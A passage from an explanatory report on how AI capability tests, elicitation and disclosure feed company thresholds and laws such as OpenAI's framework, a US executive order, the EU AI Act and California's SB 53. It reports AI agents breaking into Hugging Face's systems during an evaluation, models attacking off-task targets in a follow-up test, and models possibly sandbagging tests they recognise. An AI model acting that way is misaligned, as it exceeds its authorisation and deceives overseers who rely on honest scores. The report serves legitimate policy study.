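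Publishing the scaffold creates a smaller risk, since a developer could train a model to do well in that particular set-up. Testers can check for this by running a second, unpublished scaffold. ISED cautions that very rigid reporting rules may also encourage gaming. For example, a developer could fill in every field of a template while choosing the test conditions that suit its model best.

### Disclosure to trusted reviewers

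Some information is too sensitive to publish but still needs outside scrutiny. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it. STREAM similarly lets a company leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the model report.

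According to NIST (2026), its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements with leading developers that give it privileged access to models before and after release. The agreements provide for confidential sharing of results, and they waive the usual terms of service so that staff can try to break the safeguards.

Readers of a model report learn nothing about how a government institute's tests went if they are told only that the institute had access to the model. It might have had only a few days for testing, or found a serious problem that it can't discuss. For sensitive elicitation methods, McCaslin and colleagues ask for a statement about how rigorous the work was, which is more useful than confirmation that a document was shared.

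Even with a good statement, only a few reviewers can look for mistakes, rather than everyone who might have found one. McCaslin and colleagues support their case for public reporting with examples from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show why a company's own account of its safety tests needs checking by someone with the data and no stake in the product, though they don't show that AI developers behave the same way.

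A useful statement from a reviewer would list the material the reviewer saw, the time spent, the checks performed and who paid for the work. For example, "The institute's staff spent three weeks trying to beat our score on 40 tasks and raised it by two points" would give readers evidence about the elicitation gap without revealing any prompts. "We shared our methods with an independent institute" would not be enough.

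## Laws and company rules that attach duties to tested ability

The reporting standards above are voluntary. Other rules require measures for the models themselves, such as stronger safeguards or a government review. Some of these rules apply once a model shows a certain ability in tests, while others depend on the amount of compute used to train it or the size of its developer. Many leave the final decision to someone's judgement.

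### How a company threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is a typical company policy. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI explained that a High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, while a Critical model could create new ones.

The duties differ mainly in when they begin. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release, because such a model could do damage from inside the company.

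OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups tests by the decision they inform. It has separate headings for evaluations used to assess High and Critical biological abilities, Critical cyber abilities and High ability at AI self-improvement. Other results appear as "additional informational assessments". This lets readers see which tests OpenAI relied on for each rating.

The 2025 framework also calls for elicitation tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best available scaffolds, to approximate what a capable attacker could get from the model.

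At OpenAI, no score triggers the safeguards automatically. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and its leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic's 2023 rule left less room for judgement because it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, but choosing the tasks still required judgement.

Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and starts applying safeguards before a model reaches one. It combines early-warning tests with a wider analysis of the model and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold in some areas, called Tracked Capability Levels.

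### Why OpenAI rated Astra as Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, and the rating was for computer security. A model reaches that threshold if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems, without human help.
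- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Neither condition includes a number, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a target what the framework calls "hardened".

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that early results were too strong for it to rule out the Critical level. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it gathered more evidence and strengthened its protections. Tests rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, so it is sensible for a developer to act before it has proof of danger.

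OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September, based on automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer output tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

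The two unreported flaws are better evidence for a Critical rating than the perfect score is. The first condition concerns unknown flaws, and a model could do very well on known flaws without being able to find new ones.

In the expert-led work, Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These results come closest to meeting the first condition, but that condition requires "many" targets and this work covered only two.

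The published results are for the model with Daybreak Blue access, OpenAI's arrangement for advanced security work, rather than the version ordinary customers get. OpenAI doesn't describe the scaffold in its post, but it says Astra meets the threshold "with the right tools and access", so the rating applies to the model together with suitable software.

The security company Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

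| Irregular's test category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

These are averages on Irregular's shorter challenges. Two of the three have reached their ceiling, so they can't measure how far Astra is above Sol. Irregular's failures on hardened targets don't refute OpenAI's successes, since the targets, tools and budgets may have differed. If test results are treated as lower bounds on ability, a real success on a hardened target is stronger evidence than a failure elsewhere. But the two conclusions show that competent testers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold defined in words.

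### What the Critical rating changed

OpenAI's safeguards have to deal with two dangers: people who misuse Astra, and Astra itself taking harmful actions that nobody authorised.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse misuse more reliably. In tests that used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers, separate programs that check for misuse, and human investigations of suspicious accounts are meant to catch misuse that the model fails to refuse. OpenAI also limited advanced security work to a small group of testers at first and planned to give defenders wider access later.

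The second danger had a recent precedent in an earlier cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, during which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August under stricter security requirements.

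OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether they would attack those instead of doing the assigned work. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The capability tests determined which threshold applied, while this behaviour test helped OpenAI argue that its safeguards were good enough for release.

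OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with monitoring of the model's full runs, including its written reasoning. The company now also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and received the same Critical rating.

### The UK test of the two Astra models

On 1 December 2026, AISI published an outside check on those ratings. Its test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated network that testers can safely attack. AISI took five months to build and secure it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path for models to find. The designers planted no such route in this one, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

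The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Each model started on a separate computer that was connected to the network but had no login for it. Its only guidance was the goal of obtaining the stored password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research division's main administrator. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

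| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

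GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so the one-sided 95% lower limit on its success rate is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. That limit applies only to Zero Energy's network under these conditions. More runs there would raise the limit but wouldn't show how often the model could break into other companies' networks.

The token budget also mattered here. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, the limit in its study of shorter cyber tasks, at least half of these successes would have been failures.

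AISI listed many conditions that affect how far the result applies. Some made the task easier than a real attack, while others may have reduced the models' performance.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Shows what the model can do, not what a public user can get from it |
| Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to the attack | Easier than a network with active defenders |
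| A router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines | Easier than AISI intended |
| Some Windows security features were off, including one that protects stored login secrets | Easier than a network that uses them |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier if later updates fixed flaws that the models used |
| The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or outdated systems | Unclear, since old systems and careless users can also help an attacker |
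| No human guided the models, and AISI did not test better scaffolds or larger budgets | Results may understate what an attacker could achieve |

Of these, the router error most weakens the test as evidence of a Critical ability. The threshold's second condition is about attacks from start to finish, and the error let the models skip an early stage. The results don't show how often they would have succeeded without it. They still had to get through the protected internal systems, which is probably the harder part, and Sol failed every time on the same range.

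The test also had no active defenders. A security team watching the network might have stopped some of the attacks, since Astra was no better than Sol at evasion in Irregular's tests. Repeating the test with active defenders would show how much difference they make.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. That seems right for the second condition, since the models received only a goal and found their own way through a network with strong protections. The test is less relevant to the first condition, which requires success against many real systems.

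OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical three months before AISI's result, so that result did not trigger OpenAI's duties. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Constantin reports that AISI ran its tests between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released. That was a few days before OpenAI published the system card, but OpenAI's framework leaves the rating to OpenAI.

### The US executive order of June 2026

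The US government now has a threshold that depends directly on test results. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

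The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. Coverage therefore depends on tested ability and the director's judgement. The order's wording sets no criteria for training compute, company size or dangers other than hacking, so a model that was very good at biology but poor at hacking would not be covered.

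The order places duties on government agencies and leaves developers free to decline. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

- ask the government to determine whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it
- work with the government to choose those partners, who could use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

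The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, which may happen well before public release. The order also states that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The framework is voluntary, and the NSA can't easily test a model that its developer keeps private, so a company could avoid the "covered" label before release by not taking part. It would give up early cooperation with the government and perhaps some goodwill, but the order imposes no penalty.

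The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House did not disclose what they had produced (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, and even the range of models the framework covers was unclear, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

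Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order explicitly says it creates no licence. A voluntary review can work like a licence if companies feel unable to refuse it. But the order gives the government no power to block a release, so whether companies can realistically refuse depends on pressure not described in its text. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) predicts more modestly that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The law firm advises developers to prepare for the benchmarking and to consider whether their release dates should allow for the 30 days.

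Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also hides the test conditions. The order doesn't mention scaffolds, token budgets or elicitation. It lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and requires no public report. If the NSA tested models with a weak scaffold, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

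### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

In the EU, the main trigger is training compute. The AI Act, a binding law, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers can calculate this figure before they run any test, and they can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and may consider factors such as benchmark results and the number of users.

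A common approximation for training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

which puts it above the line. A better scaffold wouldn't change this figure, however much it raised the model's scores.

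Developers of such models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, offers one way to show compliance with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that declines must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin that allows for problems such as weak elicitation and later improvements in the model's abilities.

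Appendix 3 of that chapter sets the standard for the tests themselves. It requires three qualities:

- internal validity, which means the result is accurate for the test as run, with adequate sample sizes and no leaked test data, for example
- external validity, which means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test
- reproducibility, which means others could obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

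The appendix also requires signatories to elicit a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods, to reduce the risk that a test misses an ability or that the model deceives the testers, for instance by sandbagging. These methods include adapting the scaffold, tools and compute during the test, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Testers must elicit abilities at least as well as relevant misusers could. They must also match how people are expected to use the model, with equivalent scaffolds and tools.

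A developer may need two sets of tests to meet both requirements, because a skilled attacker might use a much better scaffold than the product's own.

Under the code, signatories describe their tests in a report to the EU's AI Office, including how they brought out the model's abilities and how scores compare across test settings. The public may get only a summary, with sensitive details removed. The AI Office therefore receives much of the information that was missing from the 2025 model reports, but outside researchers may not see it.

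### State laws and bills in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bases duties on training compute and company size. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU figure. The heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which has a combined annual revenue with its affiliates of more than $500 million.

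The 200-billion-parameter model above would fall under the EU's presumption but not under California's law. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be a frontier developer in California, but not a large one. It would have to publish basic information about the model. It would not have to publish a safety framework, even if tests showed that its model was more dangerous than a larger rival's.

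Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous abilities. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds and tests, and it doesn't require them to disclose the scaffold, token budget or elicitation methods.

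Tested ability still has indirect legal force in California. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promises certain safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, the company can't quietly ignore that promise after a worrying test result. The risk of penalties also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

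New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois also has a law.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would set its tiers by the size of the developer. Neither it nor a Senate draft from September 2026 is law.

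### Which rules require disclosure of elicitation

The table compares the main rules in this section.

| Rule | What triggers the main duties | Status | Disclosure of scaffold or elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Tested ability, then judgement by senior staff | Company policy | OpenAI chooses what to publish |
| US executive order | Classified cyber tests, then judgement by the NSA director | Voluntary for developers | Not mentioned |
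| EU AI Act | Mainly training compute; the Commission can also designate models | Binding | The Code of Practice gives the detail |
| EU Code of Practice | Being a signatory with a systemic-risk model; risk tiers then depend mainly on ability | Voluntary to sign | Elicitation methods go to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | Binding | Not specifically required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute and revenue | Binding from January 2027 | Not specifically required |

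The differences would affect how much anyone learned about the invented model Q-2, which scored 9% on NetBreach as released and 64% without refusals. Under the EU's code, the AI Office should receive the results and an account of how the testers obtained them. In California, a large developer could publish a much shorter summary. The state prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that presented the 9% as proof that Q-2 can't hack would therefore be taking a legal risk, but someone would have to find out about the 64% to show that the statement was misleading.

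## Whether a test score can support certification

Most binding rules for advanced AI start from training compute or revenue. Regulators could instead sort models into tiers by test score and certify that models in the lowest tier need no extra safeguards.

### The case for score-based tiers

A test measures what a model can do, and training compute is only one of the things that determine that. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that can give a model frontier abilities while its training compute stays below a legal threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model, or let the model use far more compute when it answers. A good test would detect the abilities however the developer produced them.

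A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful over time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a threshold set at the frontier is a sixteenth of frontier compute two years later, so it covers many ordinary models. It may still miss a dangerous one, because better algorithms let small training runs produce abilities that once required large ones.

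Score-based tiers can spare weak models the most demanding safety tests. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommend reserving the most rigorous and costly tests for models that reach a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses.

Outsiders who have access to the model and know the set-up can also check a score by rerunning the test, but they can't check training compute this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that all three jurisdictions it reviewed rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

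### The case against

When a developer's costs depend on a test score, the developer has a reason to influence it. A developer who wants a low tier can lower the score by using a weak scaffold, setting a small token budget or leaving the model's refusals in place. People usually worry about developers raising scores, for example by training on the test questions. Lowering a score is easier, and checks for leaked answers won't detect it.

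Models that recognise a test may also lower their own scores. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, warns that benchmarks may then understate the risk from the systems that most need scrutiny.

Tests also saturate. The best model scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad exam, when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%. If a regulator set a top tier at 95%, no model could honestly reach it. Saturation matters less for a single threshold in the middle of the scale, since a model that has passed 50% stays above it. It becomes a problem when a regulator later wants to distinguish among strong models.

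Low ability also doesn't imply safe behaviour, since a weak model may help anybody who asks while a more capable one refuses nearly every harmful request. The JRC report therefore proposes a dual trigger that combines a capability threshold with benchmarks of how safely the model behaves. A good result on one shouldn't cancel a bad result on the other, because safe behaviour may disappear when someone removes the safeguards.

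*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also objects that tests of dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of. Training compute at least gives some warning that a model is generally stronger, whatever its particular strengths.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds draw sharp lines. This is a common complaint about test-score thresholds, but it applies to any measure. Models that score 49% and 51% are almost equally dangerous, and so are two models just either side of a compute threshold.

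### Starting an inquiry and ending one

Many of these objections matter less if the score only triggers further work. Suppose any model scoring above 50% has to undergo deeper tests. A lower bound is enough for this purpose. If the alarm is false, the developer has paid for some extra testing.

Clearing a model requires an upper bound on what it can do, because the certificate's users will rely on the model not having the ability in question. A score below the trigger is therefore not necessarily enough to clear the model, and a rule with only one threshold tends to hide the difference between staying below the trigger and qualifying for clearance.

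### A worked rule with a 50% threshold

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. A developer's model solves 84 of 200 such tasks, or 42%. The standard error is

√(0.42 × 0.58/200) = 3.5 percentage points,

so the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 49%. The whole interval lies below the threshold, and a simple rule would clear the model.

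The regulator then adds 10 points for better scaffolds. The upper end of the interval rises to 59%, and the model no longer qualifies. Even without any allowance for chance, 42% plus 10 points is above the threshold. Whether the model qualifies therefore depends on the scaffold allowance, for which there is no agreed figure. In Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts, strong elicitation added 11 points on one benchmark and 33 on another.

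Some allowance has a precedent in a company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The policy includes "headroom" in case someone steals the model or modifies it through the company's own fine-tuning products in the months after testing. The company acknowledges in the policy that such effects are very difficult to estimate.

The table compares three rules for clearing a model on 200 tasks. The last two columns give the chance of clearance for two models whose true success rates in the tested scaffold are 52% and 45%.

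| The regulator clears the model if | Highest score that qualifies | Model at 52% | Model at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is below 50% | 49.5% | 26% | 91% |
| The upper end of the interval is below 50% | 43% | 0.7% | 31% |
| The upper end plus 10 points is below 50% | 33% | Almost zero | Less than 0.1% |

Under the first rule, a model that is over the threshold still passes about a quarter of the time. That error puts the public at risk, especially the companies whose networks the model could help someone attack. Under the second, a model at 45% usually fails to qualify. Its developer then has to pay for safeguards or delay the release, and its customers may lose useful features.

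Under the third rule, the regulator almost never clears the model at 45%. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much new scaffolds raise the score. Refusal is right if they add eight points, which brings the model to 53%, but it burdens the developer needlessly if they add only three.

A developer can qualify with a somewhat higher score by paying for a larger test. With 1,000 tasks, the interval narrows and the highest qualifying score under the third rule rises from 33% to 37%. Adding tasks can never raise that limit above 40%, because it reduces only the uncertainty from chance. Raising the limit further would require better evidence about scaffolds, so that the regulator could accept a smaller allowance.

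The rule also needs a default for inconclusive results. Showing with the same confidence that the model has already reached the 50% threshold takes a score of at least 57%, because the lower end of the interval must be above 50%. Scores between 33.5% and 56.5% are too high to clear the model and too low to show that it has reached the threshold. Clearing all models in this range shifts the risk to the public, while restricting them all shifts the burden to developers. The sensible default is more testing, with temporary safeguards until it finishes.

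### How the choice of scaffold could decide the tier

Suppose the developer runs the same model in a minimal scaffold and it scores 31%. The upper end of the interval is now about 37%, and the 10-point allowance brings it to 47%, so the model passes the strictest of the three rules. An 11-point difference is realistic, since the three models Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested lost between 8.5 and 13 points in their minimal scaffold.

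The developer could disclose its scaffold in full and truthfully explain that simple scaffolds make comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use them for ranking models, but not for certifying that models are safe. A regulator could instead name several strong scaffolds and count the highest score. Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result a little, which here counts against the developer, but the developer can reduce this error by paying for more tasks.

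The choice of tasks matters just as much. If someone replaced 40 of the tasks the model failed with 40 it could solve, its score would rise from 42% to 62% with no change in the model. Because "50%" has meaning only for a particular set of tasks, whoever selects the tasks partly determines the tier.

### Assumptions to declare

A certificate of low ability depends on assumptions that the score can't establish. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish these assumptions and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They list three assumptions for tests of an existing model. The right-hand column applies each to the hacking example.

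| Assumption | What the developer would have to defend |
|---|---|
| The threat model is comprehensive | The tasks cover every serious way an attacker could use the model, including ways that don't involve breaking into a network directly |
| The test tasks are valid stand-ins | A model that fails these tasks can't carry out a real attack by some other route |
| Elicitation was adequate | No likely attacker could get much more out of the model than the testers did |

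As with elicitation, Barnett and Thiergart think the other two assumptions are easier to defend for misuse than for a model that acts on its own.

A developer that also wants to draw conclusions about its next model must make seven more assumptions. It must assume that it has considered new threats, that warning signs reliably appear before the danger, that it has valid tasks for detecting those signs, and that it elicits the model's abilities well on those tasks. It must also assume that the gap in compute between the warning and the danger is large enough to give it time to act, that it tracks everything that raises ability, including data and algorithms, and that its forecasts from this information are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart point out that AI may become dangerous within a few generations of models, which would leave little time to build a forecasting record.

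If a developer can't justify its assumptions, the proposal bars any inference beyond the specific tests. It also suggests that regulators stop high-risk development unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of these assumptions can't be justified today, so this rule could halt much frontier work immediately. A regulator that doesn't want this result could still require developers to declare their assumptions. A developer that couldn't justify one would then be denied a certificate, and other rules would determine whether development continues.

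For the scaffold allowance, a useful declaration might read: "No scaffold available to a lone attacker will add more than 10 points within 90 days." Outsiders can challenge that claim. If somebody publishes a scaffold that adds 12 points, the assumption has failed and the certificate should lapse.

### Independent testers

An outside tester has less reason to choose a weak scaffold than the developer does. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. A tester that relies on the developer for money or access may hesitate to publish a damaging result.

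*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype that gives the lowest of its four ratings to any system the assessors couldn't examine properly, so a developer can't improve its rating by withholding access. The overall rating equals the worst rating at any stage of the system's life, so excellent documentation can't compensate for a failed test. If the 50% rule treated missing access the same way, a model would get no certificate when testers couldn't switch off its refusals.

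Independent testers can still disagree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term inter-rater reliability for the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. A regulator could measure this by having two teams test the same model separately. If the model scores 42% with one team and 55% with the other, and the successes are real in both cases, the higher score is the better guide to what an attacker could achieve.

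### Hidden test items

Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme that does this, the AI Technology Evaluation. Some participants supply unpublished datasets, each with a task, and others submit models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. It plans to expand the programme over four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests.

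The programme is still small, having begun with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in video. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and says its reports don't endorse any product. The results are blind measurements, and NIST doesn't offer them as safety certificates.

Blind testing would help a certificate that promises high performance, such as one for a diagnostic tool, because the developer can't raise the score by having the model memorise answers. It would help much less with a certificate of low ability. A developer that wants its model to fail can train it to perform badly on a whole subject, or submit it with a poor scaffold, without seeing the questions. The tester would therefore also need to fine-tune the model and be free to choose the scaffolds.

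### Expiry dates and worked certificates

Calibration laboratories issue certificates that state a measured value, its uncertainty, the method and how long the result remains valid. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) adapts that format to AI. Its worked example records a score of 0.808 with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847, along with the method and the exact version of the code. Recalibration is due 90 days after issue.

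Higher scores are better on this scale, so the user compares the lower end of the interval with the required level. If the policy requires 0.75 (an invented figure), the whole interval is above it and the user can go ahead. If the policy requires 0.80, the requirement falls inside the interval, so someone reviews the case more closely even though the score of 0.808 is above 0.80. The interval covers only measurement error under the stated conditions, so a regulator would still have to add an allowance for better elicitation.

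A certificate's expiry date should depend on how fast scaffolds improve. If new scaffolds add about two points a month on the tested tasks, a 10-point allowance lasts five months. A 90-day certificate would expire before then, but a one-year certificate would be out of date for its last seven months. The rate will differ between subjects, and testers can estimate it by rerunning an old model in each new scaffold.

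Some changes need a response before the scheduled date. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "live certification", under which a certificate remains valid only while its assumptions hold. A material change would automatically downgrade the certificate or flag it for review. For an AI model, such changes should include a new model version, a much better public scaffold and a large fall in the price of running the model. An independent body should watch for these changes, because the certificate's holder has little reason to look for them.

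An evaluation of the size AISI runs on its cyber tasks costs about $5,400, so retesting four times a year would cost roughly $22,000. A frontier developer could easily afford that, though longer tasks would cost more.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a complete self-certification process for EmoTorch, a system that recognises emotions from faces. The researchers used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. EmoTorch failed at first because its datasets had too little information on race, age and other characteristics to assess fairness. The researchers adapted the data, fixed problems with documentation, test procedures and consistency of performance, and then repeated the entire assessment.

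Two features of this process would suit tests of dangerous ability. Missing evidence counted against the system, and after making repairs the team reassessed everything, not just the parts that had failed. The obvious weakness is that the team judged its own work, which would be unacceptable where a developer benefits from a low score.

A more ambitious certificate would rest on a guarantee that doesn't depend on which prompts were sampled. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes mathematical tools that can certify, at a stated confidence level, what a model can and can't be made to do. These guarantees come with stated conditions under which they could fail, and they are close to what a regulator needs for clearance. So far they cover only single features, layers or aspects of a model, and extending them to whole systems is still a goal.

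### Training compute and the effect of inference spending

A rule based on training compute can apply before the model exists, and it affects few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a handful of companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that each does so once or twice a year.

Inference compute, which a model uses when it answers, weakens the link between training compute and ability. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that models trained with about 10²⁴ operations could match the 70% score on GPQA-Diamond of models trained with about 10²⁵, but needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300.

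Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute. The two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, so the required increase may be smaller than 25-fold. Both factors fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100.

Using more tokens at inference can only partly substitute for training compute. Scores levelled off as models used more tokens in every period studied, and models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. The benefit of extra tokens also varied between tasks. On SciCode, a programming benchmark, each extra token helped the open model gpt-oss-120b about five times as much as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla takes this as evidence that compute thresholds remain viable. The work came out of a fellowship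 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty based on such thresholds, but the analysis also reports trends that count against them.

The cost of reaching a given score on a combined index fell by a median factor of 73 per year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 25-fold increase in inference costs in about nine months. Part of the decline comes from newer, more efficient models, so someone using an old model would have to wait longer. A regulator concerned about the abilities of a 10²⁶ model should still consider a threshold nearer 10²⁵, to allow for users who spend heavily on inference.

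### Benchmark levels

A tier based on one benchmark inherits that benchmark's faults, so some proposals combine several. A study in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* uses principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that differs most between models. Its suggested benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, the hardest level of the MATH test, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The enforcement authority would pick a reference model, and models that matched its combined score would count as having high-impact capabilities.

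The weights come from data, but the threshold is openly a policy choice, which is more honest than presenting it as a scientific finding. The four suggested benchmarks are a weakness because they consist of short questions and small programs, which may barely measure a model's ability to work for hours with tools. Newer tests would help, and the authority could rerun the reference model on them to keep the tiers comparable.

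Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines many benchmarks. A general index is suitable for choosing which models to examine more closely, but it can miss a model that is strong in only one area. A model trained mainly on hacking could be mediocre overall and still cross the 50% line in the worked example.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested a yardstick that involves no tasks at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing models by how well they predict text. Suppose a text has N tokens and the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes at position i. The average loss is

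L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

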